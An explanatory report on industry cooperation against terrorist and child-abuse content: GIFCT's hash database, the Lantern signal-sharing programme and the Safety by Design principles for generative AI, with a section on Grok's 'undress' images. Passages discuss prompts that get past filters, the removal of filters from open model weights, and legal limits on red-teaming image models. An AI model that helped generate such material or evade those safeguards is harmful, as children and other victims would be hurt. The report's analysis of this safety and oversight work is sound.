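Companies have different rules about terrorism, and GIFCT's *The Definitions and Legislation Project* acknowledges that governments don't agree on a definition either. The database's founders therefore began by admitting only images and videos from groups and people on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIS. The Security Council had already decided who belonged on the list, so no company had to accept a rival's opinion of who was a terrorist.

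The list covers al-Qaida, ISIS and their associates, so a white supremacist's video did not qualify, however violent it was. In 2019 GIFCT began to admit footage that attackers had livestreamed or recorded, whatever their ideology. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in formats such as PDF. Robertson reported in *Tech company anti-terrorism initiative will increase its focus on far-right groups* that the programme would now cover white supremacists and far-right militias.

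A file can now qualify for the database because of its link to a group on the UN list, because of the behaviour it shows or promotes, or because an attacker made it during an incident that GIFCT has formally recognised. GIFCT says it set the thresholds where members broadly agree, so the taxonomy covers only severe material. A company can ban much more on its own service, and it can leave up material that is in the database.

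The wider criteria are fairer, but they require more judgement. Moderators can check a name against a sanctions list in seconds, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a video glorifies an attack or reports it. About 92 per cent of hashes now carry a behavioural label, and three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Only 2 per cent are for imminent, credible threats.

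### The joint response to attacks

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live. GIFCT created a separate label for hashes of the footage, and now considers this response the prototype of its incident procedure. It first used the full procedure that October, after a livestreamed attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

GIFCT revised the procedure in September 2025. If an attacker or accomplice films a murder or attempted murder, GIFCT's Operating Board, made up of member companies, decides whether to declare a "Perpetrator Content Incident". GIFCT then reviews the footage and alerts its members and the relevant governments, and members can add hashes under a label for that attack. It later holds a debriefing with governments and civil society groups. GIFCT has other declarations for attackers who left a large online trail but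 no footage, and for events where the facts are still unclear. In those cases, members get research and updates.

One reason for the revision was concern that AI-generated material would increasingly appear around terrorist attacks. GIFCT also set up a working group on AI in 2025, when five of its members provided AI services. Anthropic joined that year.

GIFCT and its members alerted each other to 113 violent incidents in 2025 and activated the procedure for 14 of them. Only two, in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow, led to hash sharing. Activations reached a record number in 2026.

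When a gunman murdered ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch stopped his livestream within two minutes. But *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) describes how other copies appear as soon as a platform removes one. The database now holds 46,280 hashes for Buffalo and 119,764 for the filmed killing of one person in Udaipur, India, in June 2022. People keep altering such footage to get past the filters, and every altered copy may need a new hash. GIFCT publishes no figures on how quickly members find the copies or how many people see them before that, so it is hard to tell how much the procedure helps.

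### Members, money and control

GIFCT's last two annual reports allow a comparison.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct images, videos and texts | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Hashes with feedback from other members | about 2% | about 2% |

The database gained about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items did not change. Most of the growth probably came from new versions of items already listed, although deletions may have offset some new items.

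A record seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Snap and Roblox. X, formerly Twitter and one of the founders, left. GIFCT says X wanted to focus on its internal trust and safety work, which means writing rules against abuse, detecting breaches and acting on them. Before X left, the Sunday Times had reported that GIFCT was worried about X's seat on its board because of Hamas material on the platform, according to New India Abroad's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*. The Sunday Times also said that X's owner, Elon Musk, had let banned extremists return and dismissed much of the moderation staff. Responsible Care, too, had a shared badge whose credibility could be damaged by a member's conduct.

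GIFCT also made dues compulsory in 2025, which limits free riding. Ordinary members' contributions had been voluntary, so a company could use the database while the founders paid for it. GIFCT's income that year was $3.8 million, including some money from outside the membership. It spent about $216,000 directly on the database and incident response, a small sum for a system whose members have more than five billion monthly users combined.

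A member that pays its dues can search the database without contributing any hashes. The annual reports don't show which companies supplied the entries.

The founding companies controlled GIFCT's Operating Board until the end of 2025. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still have permanent seats, but the members elected Discord and Twitch to join them for 2026, and GIFCT has since opened another elected seat.

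### The "content cartel" criticism

The best-known objection to this kind of cooperation comes from the legal scholar evelyn douek. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms act together against content or users without adequate outside oversight.

Suppose Dropbox mistakes a human rights group's video of a bombing for propaganda. If only Dropbox removes it, the group can post the video somewhere else. But if Dropbox adds the video's hash to a shared database, several other companies may remove it too, and the group may never learn which company made the mistake. Small companies are especially likely to follow the database because they have few moderators. The largest platforms can then end up setting the rules for everyone, and one company's decision can look like the industry's considered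 view.

Outsiders cannot easily find such a mistake, because only GIFCT and participating members can search the database, and even a researcher with access would see numbers instead of videos. The essay accepts that platforms sometimes have good reason to cooperate, but argues that they should be accountable when they do.

GIFCT's main reply is that every member makes its own decision about a match. This is a substantial safeguard, because a reviewer at Vimeo can watch the uploaded video rather than rely on Dropbox's judgment. But each company also decides how it uses the database, and GIFCT does not publish how often a person reviews a match before the company acts. If a company removes every match automatically, it is in practice relying on the judgment of the member that added the entry.

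Members can also record whether they agree with an entry. The vast majority of this feedback is favourable, but it covers only 2 per cent of hashes, and members choose which ones to comment on. It is therefore of almost no use for estimating the error rate in the rest.

GIFCT has responded to the criticism by asking outsiders for advice. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out a human rights assessment in 2021, and GIFCT now requires members to commit publicly to respecting human rights. GIFCT also presents its elected board seats as a response to the assessment, though the first elected companies took their places more than four years later. For GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the terrorism research consortium START recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT promised to carry out the recommendations during 2025, but the share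 of hashes with feedback was no higher at the end of that year.

GIFCT's advisory committee includes governments and has a civil society majority, but it can only advise, and the company-run board reviews its membership. In the 2025 report, the committee's chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote that members unanimously wanted "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and the board, which sounds like a polite complaint. GIFCT has been reshaping the committee in 2026.

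Most of the figures here come from the annual reports, which are not always consistent. The 2024 edition lists seven incident activations for that year, while the next edition lists five for the same year, leaving out Mumbai and Aleppo without explanation. More importantly, neither gives the number of matches, how many files members removed because of them, or how many users successfully appealed. Those figures would show whether errors spread from one company to another.

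An outside audit would be difficult because GIFCT does not store the files. Each member keeps its own originals and eventually deletes them under privacy law. GIFCT allows members to withdraw a hash when this happens but does not appear to require it, so some hashes may have no original left to check. Tech Against Terrorism, a separate organisation, keeps an archive of 53,990 files behind its own hash list, which makes checking easier but means holding a large collection of terrorist material. GIFCT could avoid holding such a collection by letting an auditor sample recent matches at the member companies, where the uploaded copies should still exist.

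Matching hashes also cannot track a person who moves between services without reposting a known file. GIFCT's members have drawn up a non-disclosure agreement so that their investigators can exchange other signals of suspected abuse, such as web addresses. Companies already share such signals about child abuse through Lantern. GIFCT has promised to consult human rights specialists on safeguards, which are needed because a signal can point to a particular person in a way that the hash of a video does not.

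## Lantern: passing signals about child abuse between platforms

A hash can identify a copy of a known file, but an adult who is grooming a child (gaining her trust in order to abuse her) may not send any files. He might meet her in an online game and then ask her to move to a private messaging app. The game company sees a friendly chat that ends, and the messaging company sees two people who seem to know each other already. If he later pressures her into sending pictures of herself, the pictures are new, so no database contains their hashes.

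Such requests are common. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* cites research by Thorn, a child safety organisation, in which two thirds of minors said that someone they had met online had asked them to move from a public forum to a private conversation on another platform. Banning the man from one service may not stop him, because he may move to one of the many other apps he uses, as Meta (2023) noted at Lantern's launch.

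Lantern lets the game company warn the messaging company about the man's account. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse, started the programme in August 2023 after a two-year pilot and announced it that November. The alliance had 60 members at the end of 2025. According to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, its board includes people from Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, which compete hard for teenagers' attention.

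### Who may join

Lantern is free to join, and a company doesn't have to belong to the Tech Coalition. Technology companies and financial institutions can apply, but governments, police forces, charities and researchers cannot.

An applicant must have staff who can review signals by hand, published rules against child sexual exploitation, and a privacy policy that explains when it shares users' information. It also needs an appeals process and a way to report illegal activity to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, or to a similar body. Existing participants also review the application, according to the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), which the Tech Coalition commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) before the launch. This gives competitors some say over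 who joins, which could raise antitrust concerns about exclusion, but published criteria and free entry lessen those concerns.

Twelve companies had joined by the end of 2023, and 31 by the end of 2025. The current figure is 35.

### From one company's discovery to another's investigation

Some signals concern content, such as the hash of an abusive image, the address of a web page that hosts it, or a code word that offenders use to find it. Others identify the account behind an incident, usually by username or email address.

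A company first deals with the abuse on its own service. Before it uploads a signal, a person must have reviewed the case, and five conditions must hold:

- The law permits the company to share the information.
- The upload complies with the agreement that all participants have signed.
- The signal relates to a breach of the company's own rules against child sexual exploitation.
- The company's public terms of service and privacy policy allow the sharing.
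- The signal is necessary and proportionate. A username may be enough, for instance, where a full chat log would be excessive.

The company then labels the signal with at least one tag from a common list of harms, and states how severe the breach was and whether it has reviewed the case. It can add the name of another platform where the offender seems to be active, or its NCMEC report number. It can also restrict the signal to selected companies.

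A company that receives a signal must not treat it as proof. It looks for related activity on its own service and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. It reports any illegal activity to the authorities. It can also choose to tell Lantern whether the signal was useful and what action it took.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes one such case. Twitch reported some activity to NCMEC and shared signals about it through Lantern. Meta used the signals to find the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be sexually exploiting several boys. It also found an Instagram account on which he allegedly posed as a teenage girl to obtain explicit pictures. Public information suggested he was the head coach of a children's football academy in Britain. Meta sent its findings to NCMEC, and British police later confirmed they had arrested him. He was on bail and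 still under investigation when the Tech Coalition described the case.

Twitch gave away very little that a competitor could use. It did not have to explain how it had detected the man, and Meta learned nothing about Twitch's prices, plans or ordinary users. Lantern poses a much greater risk to users' privacy than to companies' commercial secrets. An entry may include a person's name, date of birth and contact details, and a false accusation harms that person.

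Sharing signals takes staff time, and companies can easily receive them without sharing any. Fifteen companies shared signals in 2025, up from eight the year before, and about half of the participants sent none. The Tech Coalition lets those companies keep receiving signals, but it publishes the names of enrolled companies that don't yet contribute regularly. In 2025 these included Adobe, Cloudflare, OnlyFans and Zoom. Some may be new, and a company that only receives signals still helps if it removes offenders.

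### Two million signals and what came of them

By the end of 2025, participants had shared 2,047,982 signals and reported 353,806 enforcement actions that resulted from them. The annual figures vary widely.

| | Pilot to end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals with account information | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Actions on accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
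| Actions on web addresses | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Actions on pieces of content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, a summary on its website, is inconsistent about which 2025 figure is for web addresses and which is for content. Only the table's version fits the programme's running totals.

Account information distinguishes Lantern from a hash database, but it fell from a fifth of all signals in the first period to 0.7 per cent in 2025. Nearly all the other signals in 2025 were web addresses or hashes. The Tech Coalition acknowledges the decline and is asking companies to send several pieces of information about each offender, so that recipients are more likely to find a match.

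The number of accounts that recipients acted on fell by more than two thirds in 2025, even though the number of signals more than tripled and 26 companies reported results instead of 10. Abuse is unlikely to have fallen that much. A few large batches can change the totals substantially. During the pilot, for example, web addresses from the file-hosting company MEGA led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. The Tech Coalition warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies process signals and record outcomes.

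It describes the totals as a minimum because companies don't have to report their results. That is reasonable for the number of actions, but even complete reporting would not show how much abuse Lantern prevented. One reason is that the totals count accounts rather than people. In another case from 2025, the payments company Block closed 18 Cash App accounts in a single network, and anyone who loses an account may open a new one. More than a third of all the actions since the pilot were blocks that companies placed in 2024 on sharing particular web addresses on their services. Hosts took down only 12,033 addresses that year, and people can still reach a page by another route if its host leaves it up.

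The totals also don't show what would have happened without Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025) describes the actions as outcomes that would not have been possible without cooperation between companies, but it excludes only what the sender of the signal had already done. The recipient might have found the same account by itself later. Roblox and Discord have both received signals about accounts they had already removed.

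The number of bans alone doesn't show how much Lantern protects children. Suppose a company bans 200 people because of Lantern signals. If it would have caught 150 of them within a month anyway, Lantern led to 50 extra bans and removed the other 150 people up to a month sooner. The benefit then depends on how many children those 200 people would otherwise have reached, and on how many of the 200 came back.

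Better measurement would start by counting how many signals match an account and how many of those accounts the recipient already knew about, and by recording how long each offender stayed active after the first company noticed him. In one small trial that published a figure of this kind, a platform passed confirmed offenders' usernames directly to another, which acted on 73.5 per cent of them. To estimate how much abuse Lantern prevents, researchers would also need a comparison group. Withholding warnings about child abusers to create one would be indefensible, but companies connect to Lantern at different times, and four participants had yet to connect at the end of 2025. Researchers could compare changes at newly connected companies with those at companies still waiting, as economists did with members and non-members of Responsible Care. They would need data that Lantern does not give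 them.

The Tech Coalition plans to collect outcomes throughout the year instead of relying on an annual survey. It also plans to record when a signal matches something the recipient had already dealt with, which would at least separate new discoveries from old ones.

### Limits on what companies share

All participants sign a common legal agreement, and the Tech Coalition can expel a company that breaks it. Each year participants complete training, a compliance survey and an assessment of how they protect the data. One of the 26 participants failed to meet the requirements in 2024 and had to leave. In 2025 all 30 that were due for review passed. The Tech Coalition runs these checks itself and relies heavily on what companies tell it, so they are much weaker than an independent audit.

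Lantern follows the principle of data minimisation, which means sharing and keeping no more personal information than the purpose requires. Companies may not upload passport or social security numbers, details of someone's job or education, or sensitive personal characteristics. Signals expire under a retention policy, and only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it.

At first the programme also excluded all information about children and teenagers, apart from hashes of abuse images. BSR supported this exclusion unless evidence showed that the information was necessary. Companies have since found more cases in which the main offender appears to be a minor, and in 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for such cases. The sender must take extra care to confirm that sharing is justified, and the signal goes only to the company directly concerned.

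Participants also promise not to accept direct contributions to the database from governments or anyone acting for them. They must challenge official attempts to get access, and disclose within 14 days any government request or attempt to influence the programme. The Tech Coalition's own policy is to refuse requests whenever it can, and otherwise hand over the minimum the law requires. Three companies told it of requests in 2024, but the 2025 report does not give a figure.

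Some police information can still reach Lantern under these rules. The investigation that led Block to the 18 Cash App accounts began when police asked Meta about a suspect. Meta investigated, found what appeared to be a wider network, and shared signals about it. This did not break the ban, because Meta made its own inquiries and chose what to upload. But a government can influence what enters Lantern by choosing whom to ask a company about.

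One competitor, Meta, also hosts Lantern's database on ThreatExchange, a system it developed and provides free of charge. The Tech Coalition decides who gets access and can move the programme elsewhere, but BSR warned that the arrangement might reduce its independence.

### The human rights assessment

BSR's central concern, which critics had also raised about GIFCT's database, was that one company's mistake could spread to others. In Lantern the mistake may be a false accusation of grooming, which other companies see without the conversation behind it. If several ban the user, he has to appeal to each separately. The assessment also considered the risk that governments could use the data to track or arrest people.

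BSR thought mistakes were more likely with grooming than with abuse images, because companies and countries define grooming differently. Political campaigners have accused gay and transgender people of grooming merely for discussing sexuality or gender with young people, and a biased moderator could turn such an accusation into a signal. Sex workers are at risk of being wrongly flagged because they post more sexual material. Software that estimates age is less accurate for people of colour, so it may mistake an adult for a child.

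The main protection, as at GIFCT, is the recipient's own review. BSR doubted that every company would carry one out. It found that most participants reviewed signals manually, but that others might act on them automatically and that small companies often lack staff. Legal pressure to remove abuse could also push a company to act on every signal. The volume has grown a great deal since then, to nearly a million new signals a year. At the end of 2025, 22 companies were using Lantern through its user interface and only five had connected their own systems to it. Most of them probably look at only a small part of the new signals.

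BSR made 19 recommendations. When the Tech Coalition published its response, it had implemented nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It has since made training compulsory, introduced the common list of tags, and required two-factor authentication for access to the database. It also said in 2024 that it was prioritizing small, high-quality uploads over bulk data, though the following year's figures show little sign of this.

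BSR also recommended investigating outside audits and access for trusted researchers once the programme had matured. The Tech Coalition replied that it would explore whether privacy law allowed either, and its 2025 report announces neither. The report also gives no number for mistaken signals or successful appeals. Companies removed 44,210 signals during the year, but that total combines expired signals with ones that should not have been there. BSR had said that reporting should let outsiders judge whether Lantern achieves its goals, but the published figures are not enough for them to do so.

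### Banks and payment firms

In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures unless the victim sends money or more pictures. A social media company may see the threat but not the payment, while a payment company sees an ordinary transfer. In August 2024 the Tech Coalition began a trial to connect the two, first with Western Union and Block and later with PayPal.

Technology companies sent the payment firms signals only after confirming that a case involved money. The payment firms used a separate database and could not see the rest of Lantern. According to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*, the trial produced 1,935 signals and 108 investigations. Some led to reports to the US government. Signals worked best when they included the date and amount of a known transaction, and the payment firms often needed more context than they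 got.

The Tech Coalition made the arrangement permanent in 2025 and has since opened it to firms outside the United States (*Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide*). Financial firms still may not send signals. The Tech Coalition presents this as a safeguard and added special terms to the legal agreement to comply with American financial regulation, but it does not name a law that forbids all sharing. American financial firms must, however, keep their suspicious activity reports to the government confidential, so a payment company could not tell Snap that it had filed one about a customer.

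Payment firms can still give feedback on signals and report what they did with them. But if a firm identifies a seller of abuse material from his transactions, it cannot use Lantern to warn the platform where he advertises. The restriction protects customers' financial privacy but prevents some useful warnings.

A mistaken signal can also do more damage in the financial programme, since losing a payment account may make it hard to receive wages or pay rent. BSR warned in 2023 that industries outside technology were much less aware of the human rights risks of sharing data. After the trial, it reviewed the financial programme and recommended strictly enforcing the existing rules, including handling appeals carefully.

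### AI companies and AI-generated material

The Tech Coalition's current Lantern page, *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, lists OpenAI as a participant, and OpenAI also has a seat on the coalition's board. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which develop AI models as well as running large platforms, take part in Lantern too. Stability AI, which makes image generators, and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the Tech Coalition in 2025, but joining the coalition does not automatically make a company part of Lantern.

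Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse material in 2025, compared with 327 in 2024. All were web addresses shared by social media companies. Most often they led to "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. The increase does not measure how fast such material is spreading, because companies choose what to upload and may only recently have started looking for these links.

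AI developers could contribute different information, such as the accounts of people who try to generate abuse images and the prompts they use. Lantern already accepts prompts as signals. A prompt that got past a company's filters would be especially useful to other developers, but it would also reveal a weakness in the company's product, so the company might want to keep it secret for commercial reasons. The Tech Coalition planned a working group for AI companies in 2026 to decide what they should share and how.

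In 2025, BSR reviewed the sharing of AI-related signals. It expected that, because of AI, companies would find more abuse material, offenders would more likely be minors, and police would need more detailed information. The Tech Coalition's members have written a standard form for reporting AI-generated abuse images to NCMEC, with space for the prompt and the output. They wrote another for images that a developer's staff produce by accident while testing a model's safeguards, so that investigators do not waste time looking for a suspect.

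## Safety by Design: one set of child safety principles for different AI businesses

Lantern helps companies respond to abuse that has already happened. AI developers can also make their models less able to produce abuse images. In April 2024 ten companies promised to work on this and adopted a set of principles from Thorn, which makes software for detecting child abuse material, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

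These companies run very different businesses. Anthropic sells access to its models but doesn't release them for download. Meta has released model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and alter it. Civitai runs a website where people share image models they made. Google builds models and runs a search engine.

Members don't have to show one another their data, models or test results. Each promises to follow the principles in its own business and to publish its progress. This protects commercial secrets well but makes it hard to tell how much each company has done.

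### How the companies wrote the principles

Thorn and All Tech Is Human set up a working group with AI companies in July 2023. The resulting paper, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), credits several of them as co-authors, including Amazon's cloud AI business, Civitai and Stability AI. Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, and the chatbot developer Inflection also helped write it, but neither is on the list of companies that committed to it.

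An earlier draft survives because Thorn and All Tech Is Human sent it to NIST, the US standards agency, as *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. It was stricter than the final paper in at least three places. Under the draft, all developers had to keep pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content, because a model that learns both may combine them. The final paper largely limits this to open source models and requires only "best efforts". The draft also required developers whose model produced abuse material in a test to retrain it until the same prompt no longer worked, while the final version requires only that the model be "less able" to produce it. Finally, sites that host other people's models had to test each one before hosting it, but the published paper lets them rely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire if testing isn't feasible.

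Neither document shows who asked for these changes, and some have a reasonable technical explanation. For example, nobody can guarantee that a model will never repeat a bad output. But all three changes made the paper easier for companies to sign.

### Nine principles and 23 recommended measures

The nine principles follow the life of a model.

- In development, companies promise to keep abuse material out of training data, test what their models can produce, and make AI-generated images identifiable.
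- When they deploy a model, they promise to guard it against abusive use, host models responsibly, and tell other developers what safety work they have done.
- Afterwards, they promise to remove tools made for abuse from their platforms and search results, invest in research, and fight abuse material on their own services.

The paper then recommends 23 measures and labels each with the kinds of business it applies to (developers, sites that host models or data, social platforms or search engines). Many are also marked as relevant to open models, closed models or both. Each measure has "variables" that a company can scale up or down. For testing, these include how often the company tests, whether it uses its own staff or outsiders, and whether people or software run the tests.

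A company could commit to the principles alone or to the measures as well. Meta (2024) committed to principles "to be applied as appropriate". Two companies can therefore meet the same commitment with very different amounts of work.

### What the same principle requires of each business

The table shows how three of the principles apply to four kinds of business. More than one column applies to a company such as Google.

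| | Selling access to a closed model | Releasing model weights | Hosting other people's models | Running a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean the training data** | Avoid risky sources; remove abuse material | The same, and try to separate children from adult sexual content | Check data that users upload to train models | No training data of its own |
| **Test for abuse** | Test during development and before release | The same, but with no way to recall the model | Test before hosting, or use the developer's answers | No model of its own |
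| **Control distribution** | Scan prompts and outputs; ban abusers | Set rules for users it mostly cannot see | Remove models made for abuse | Remove links to such models and to "nudify" services |

Cleaning the training data matters most for a company that releases its model's weights. If a closed model has learned to combine children with sexual content, its developer can still block the prompt or check the picture before the user sees it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can switch such filters off. Clean training data still makes abuse harder, though a determined offender can train the model further on abuse images.

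Companies that report the same figures can clean their data in very different ways. Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, and Mistral AI both reported auditing 100 per cent of their datasets. Metaphysic had people look at every item the studios sent, while Mistral used software that removes nudity. The coalition's first annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), points out that abuse material can differ from other nudity, for instance because its makers try to hide where they produced it, and that exploitative pictures may show a child with clothes on. A nudity filter can miss both. The risk at Mistral was lower than this comparison suggests, because it offered no image generator of its own.

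Civitai reported that it had no training data to clean because it doesn't build models. But its users can upload pictures to train small add-ons for existing models, and Civitai said it checked all of these uploads and found 74 instances of abuse material. Google takes many of its training datasets from sources that already have child safety protections, such as Search, which removed more than a million web addresses for abuse material in 2024.

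For testing, Google wrote over 19,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and evaluated more than 700,000 responses in 2024. A company that finds a problem in a closed model after release can add a filter the next day, but it can't add one to copies of an open model on other people's computers. Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend that if a model can produce abuse images and the developer can't fix this, the model should be offered only as an online service. This is probably the paper's most expensive recommendation for a company whose business depends on releasing weights.

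By the time of the annual report, Civitai had neither started testing new models before hosting them nor added child safety questions to its model upload form. It said that automated testing at this scale needed more computing hardware than it had. It had also not added safeguards to all the risky models already on its site, including versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model that in November 2024 was the most popular base model among offenders on dark web forums devoted to child abuse. Portnoff and Simpson recorded these gaps under the principle on hosting models. They found no gap under the separate principle on testing during development, because Civitai develops no models.

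Controlling distribution is easiest with a closed model. OpenAI, for instance, reported using software that estimates whether a picture shows a minor, and restricting edits to pictures that do. A company gives up that control when it lets people run its software themselves. Invoke, which joined the coalition in July 2024, offers image generation both as an online service and as downloadable software. On the online service, it detected 3,302 prompts seeking sexual content involving children, but it cannot count such prompts in the downloadable version.

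A hosting site can block a model built for abuse by comparing the file's hash with a list of known hashes. Civitai reported removing 258 such models and blocking 380 attempts to upload one. The paper recommends exact hashes, so a small change to the file avoids a match. Invoke uses a shared list from Thorn, while Civitai said it added the models it found to an internal list, which does not help other sites.

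Search engines can remove links to abusive tools, but the tools stay online. OpenAI has the same duty as search engines because ChatGPT can search the web, and the company blocks pages on a list from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. In October 2025, Thorn's *Safety by Design* called hosting and search "untapped chokepoints", because sites did not consistently check models before hosting them and search engines did not consistently remove abusive tools from results.

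The paper also suggests two kinds of sharing that would reveal more. Companies could pool training data they had already cleaned and build a common collection of prompts known to produce abuse images. The paper lists both as future opportunities, outside its 23 measures, and acknowledges that sharing clean data might conflict with the confidentiality of companies' datasets. A collection of working prompts would be useful to offenders as well as testers, so it would need tight control.

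### When testing is a crime

The most direct way to test whether an image model will produce abuse images is to ask it for one. Meta told Thorn that US federal law makes it illegal to create or attempt to create such material, even to test a safety system. On that reading, a tester commits a crime if the model produces the image and may commit one even if it refuses. The coalition's principle on testing therefore applies only "within the bounds of law", and Google likewise says it tests as far as the law permits.

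Thorn and All Tech Is Human suggest an indirect method, in which a company checks separately whether its model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. If the model does both well and is good at combining things it learned separately, it can probably produce abuse images too. The method is useful for spotting a dangerous model but much less useful for checking a repair. A model trained not to combine the two may still be able to produce each separately, so the developer won't know whether the repair worked.

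The other method feeds the model's output straight into software that recognises abuse images and returns a score without displaying a picture. This spares staff from seeing the image, but a prosecutor might still consider using this method an attempt to create one. Thorn and All Tech Is Human tell companies to consult a lawyer.

More than a year later, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025), a presentation by one of the coalition's organisers, still listed legal ambiguity about testing image and video models among the main difficulties, along with the lack of standard test data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that much AI safety research assumes freedoms that people working against child abuse do not have.

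In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law so that it could authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run these tests.

American efforts have relied more on cooperation between companies and officials. The Tech Coalition announced that it would help companies explore ways of testing, with input from the Department of Justice. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to work with law enforcement agencies on legal testing "where possible". But advice from officials protects companies less reliably than a statute would. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to clarify when an attempt is a crime and to create a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse material. Thorn also wants formal partnerships between companies and governments, partly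 because outside testers can find problems that a company's own staff miss.

### What the companies reported

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report its progress every three months. According to Portnoff, only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed to do so. The eight others, which include all the largest companies, agreed to report once a year.

The first annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey or refer Thorn to their existing public reports. Portnoff and Simpson say confidentiality was part of the reason for this arrangement. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links. Google's *Working together to combat AI-facilitated child sexual abuse and exploitation* (2025) follows the order of the principles, which makes it easier to check against them.

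The report compares a company's promises with its actions only if the company agreed to the comparison, as Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI did. Readers can see a list of unfinished work at these four smaller companies but not at Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, so the smaller companies look worse partly because they were more open.

The companies also counted different things.

| Company | What it counted | Number | Reports to NCMEC |
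|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abuse material uploaded by users | 859 | 859 |
| Google | Abuse material uploaded with prompts in 2024 | more than 600 | more than 600 |
| Civitai | Prompts seeking sexual content involving children | 338,292 | 191 |
| Invoke | Prompts seeking sexual content involving children | 3,302 | 3,302 |
| Mistral AI | Abuse material uploaded by users | 0 | 0 |

Invoke sent NCMEC as many reports as it detected prompts, while Civitai sent one for about every 1,770 prompts because it counted only the abuse images that its reviewers confirmed. These figures don't show that Invoke is stricter or that Civitai's filters stopped nearly every attempt. Mistral could not yet give a number for prompts, and it declined to publish how accurate its detection software is.

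Thorn did not audit any of the figures, and some of Civitai's look odd. Civitai reported showing users 1,691,460 warnings, exactly five times its number of abusive prompts. It explained that it warns people before it has established what they intend. That would account for a higher number, but an exact multiple suggests that somebody calculated one figure from the other. Civitai's running total of blocked uploads also appears to fall, which should not happen: a summary by Thorn (2025) gives more than 400 by October 2024, while the annual report gives 380 for the whole period since Civitai joined. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a change of definition, which an auditor would have asked for.

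Regular reporting did not make companies fix known problems quickly. In July 2024 Thorn noted that Civitai needed to test models before hosting them and that Metaphysic needed regular testing for abuse. In October both reported no further progress; Civitai cited other priorities, and Metaphysic was busy raising money. The annual report showed the same gaps. All eleven companies remained on Thorn's list, and Thorn has since said annual reporting is for companies "who choose to participate".

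Thorn concluded in October 2025 that the approach works when companies apply it rigorously, citing hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of models removed. These results are useful, but a high number of blocked attempts can also mean more people are trying. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* says reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, partly because more AI companies had started reporting. Neither set of figures shows how much abuse the principles prevented.

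Thorn is also not fully independent. It sells detection software and advice to technology companies, and OpenAI uses its software. This gives Thorn expertise that few others have, but also a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reports on. In the longer term, Thorn plans to turn the principles into a technical standard that outside auditors could use. In September 2025, a working group at the standards body IEEE voted to send a draft to ballot.

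More consistent reporting would help in the meantime. Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* adapts the alliance's existing reporting framework for companies that develop AI models, but the framework is flexible guidance, so a company can choose measures that suit it. Comparing companies would require common definitions, such as what counts as an abusive prompt, and figures for how often the safeguards fail.

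### The Grok images

In late 2025 people began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to "undress" photographs of women and children on X. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those images showed people who appeared to be women.

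xAI was not among the eleven companies in the coalition, so it had broken no promise to Thorn. The principles also deal with children, and many of the victims were adults, though the paper encourages companies to apply the same measures to intimate images of adults. Several of those measures address what went wrong. A company following them would have tested the image tool before release, started with a small group of users, and scanned both the requests and the pictures.

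Signing the principles might not have made xAI do any of this. Thorn tries to hold companies to account by publishing progress reports, promoting standards and advising legislators, none of which can stop a product. A member in xAI's position could have sent Thorn a link to its own report and declined to have it compared with its promises. Civitai's experience suggests that even a company that accepts the comparison can leave serious gaps for a year.

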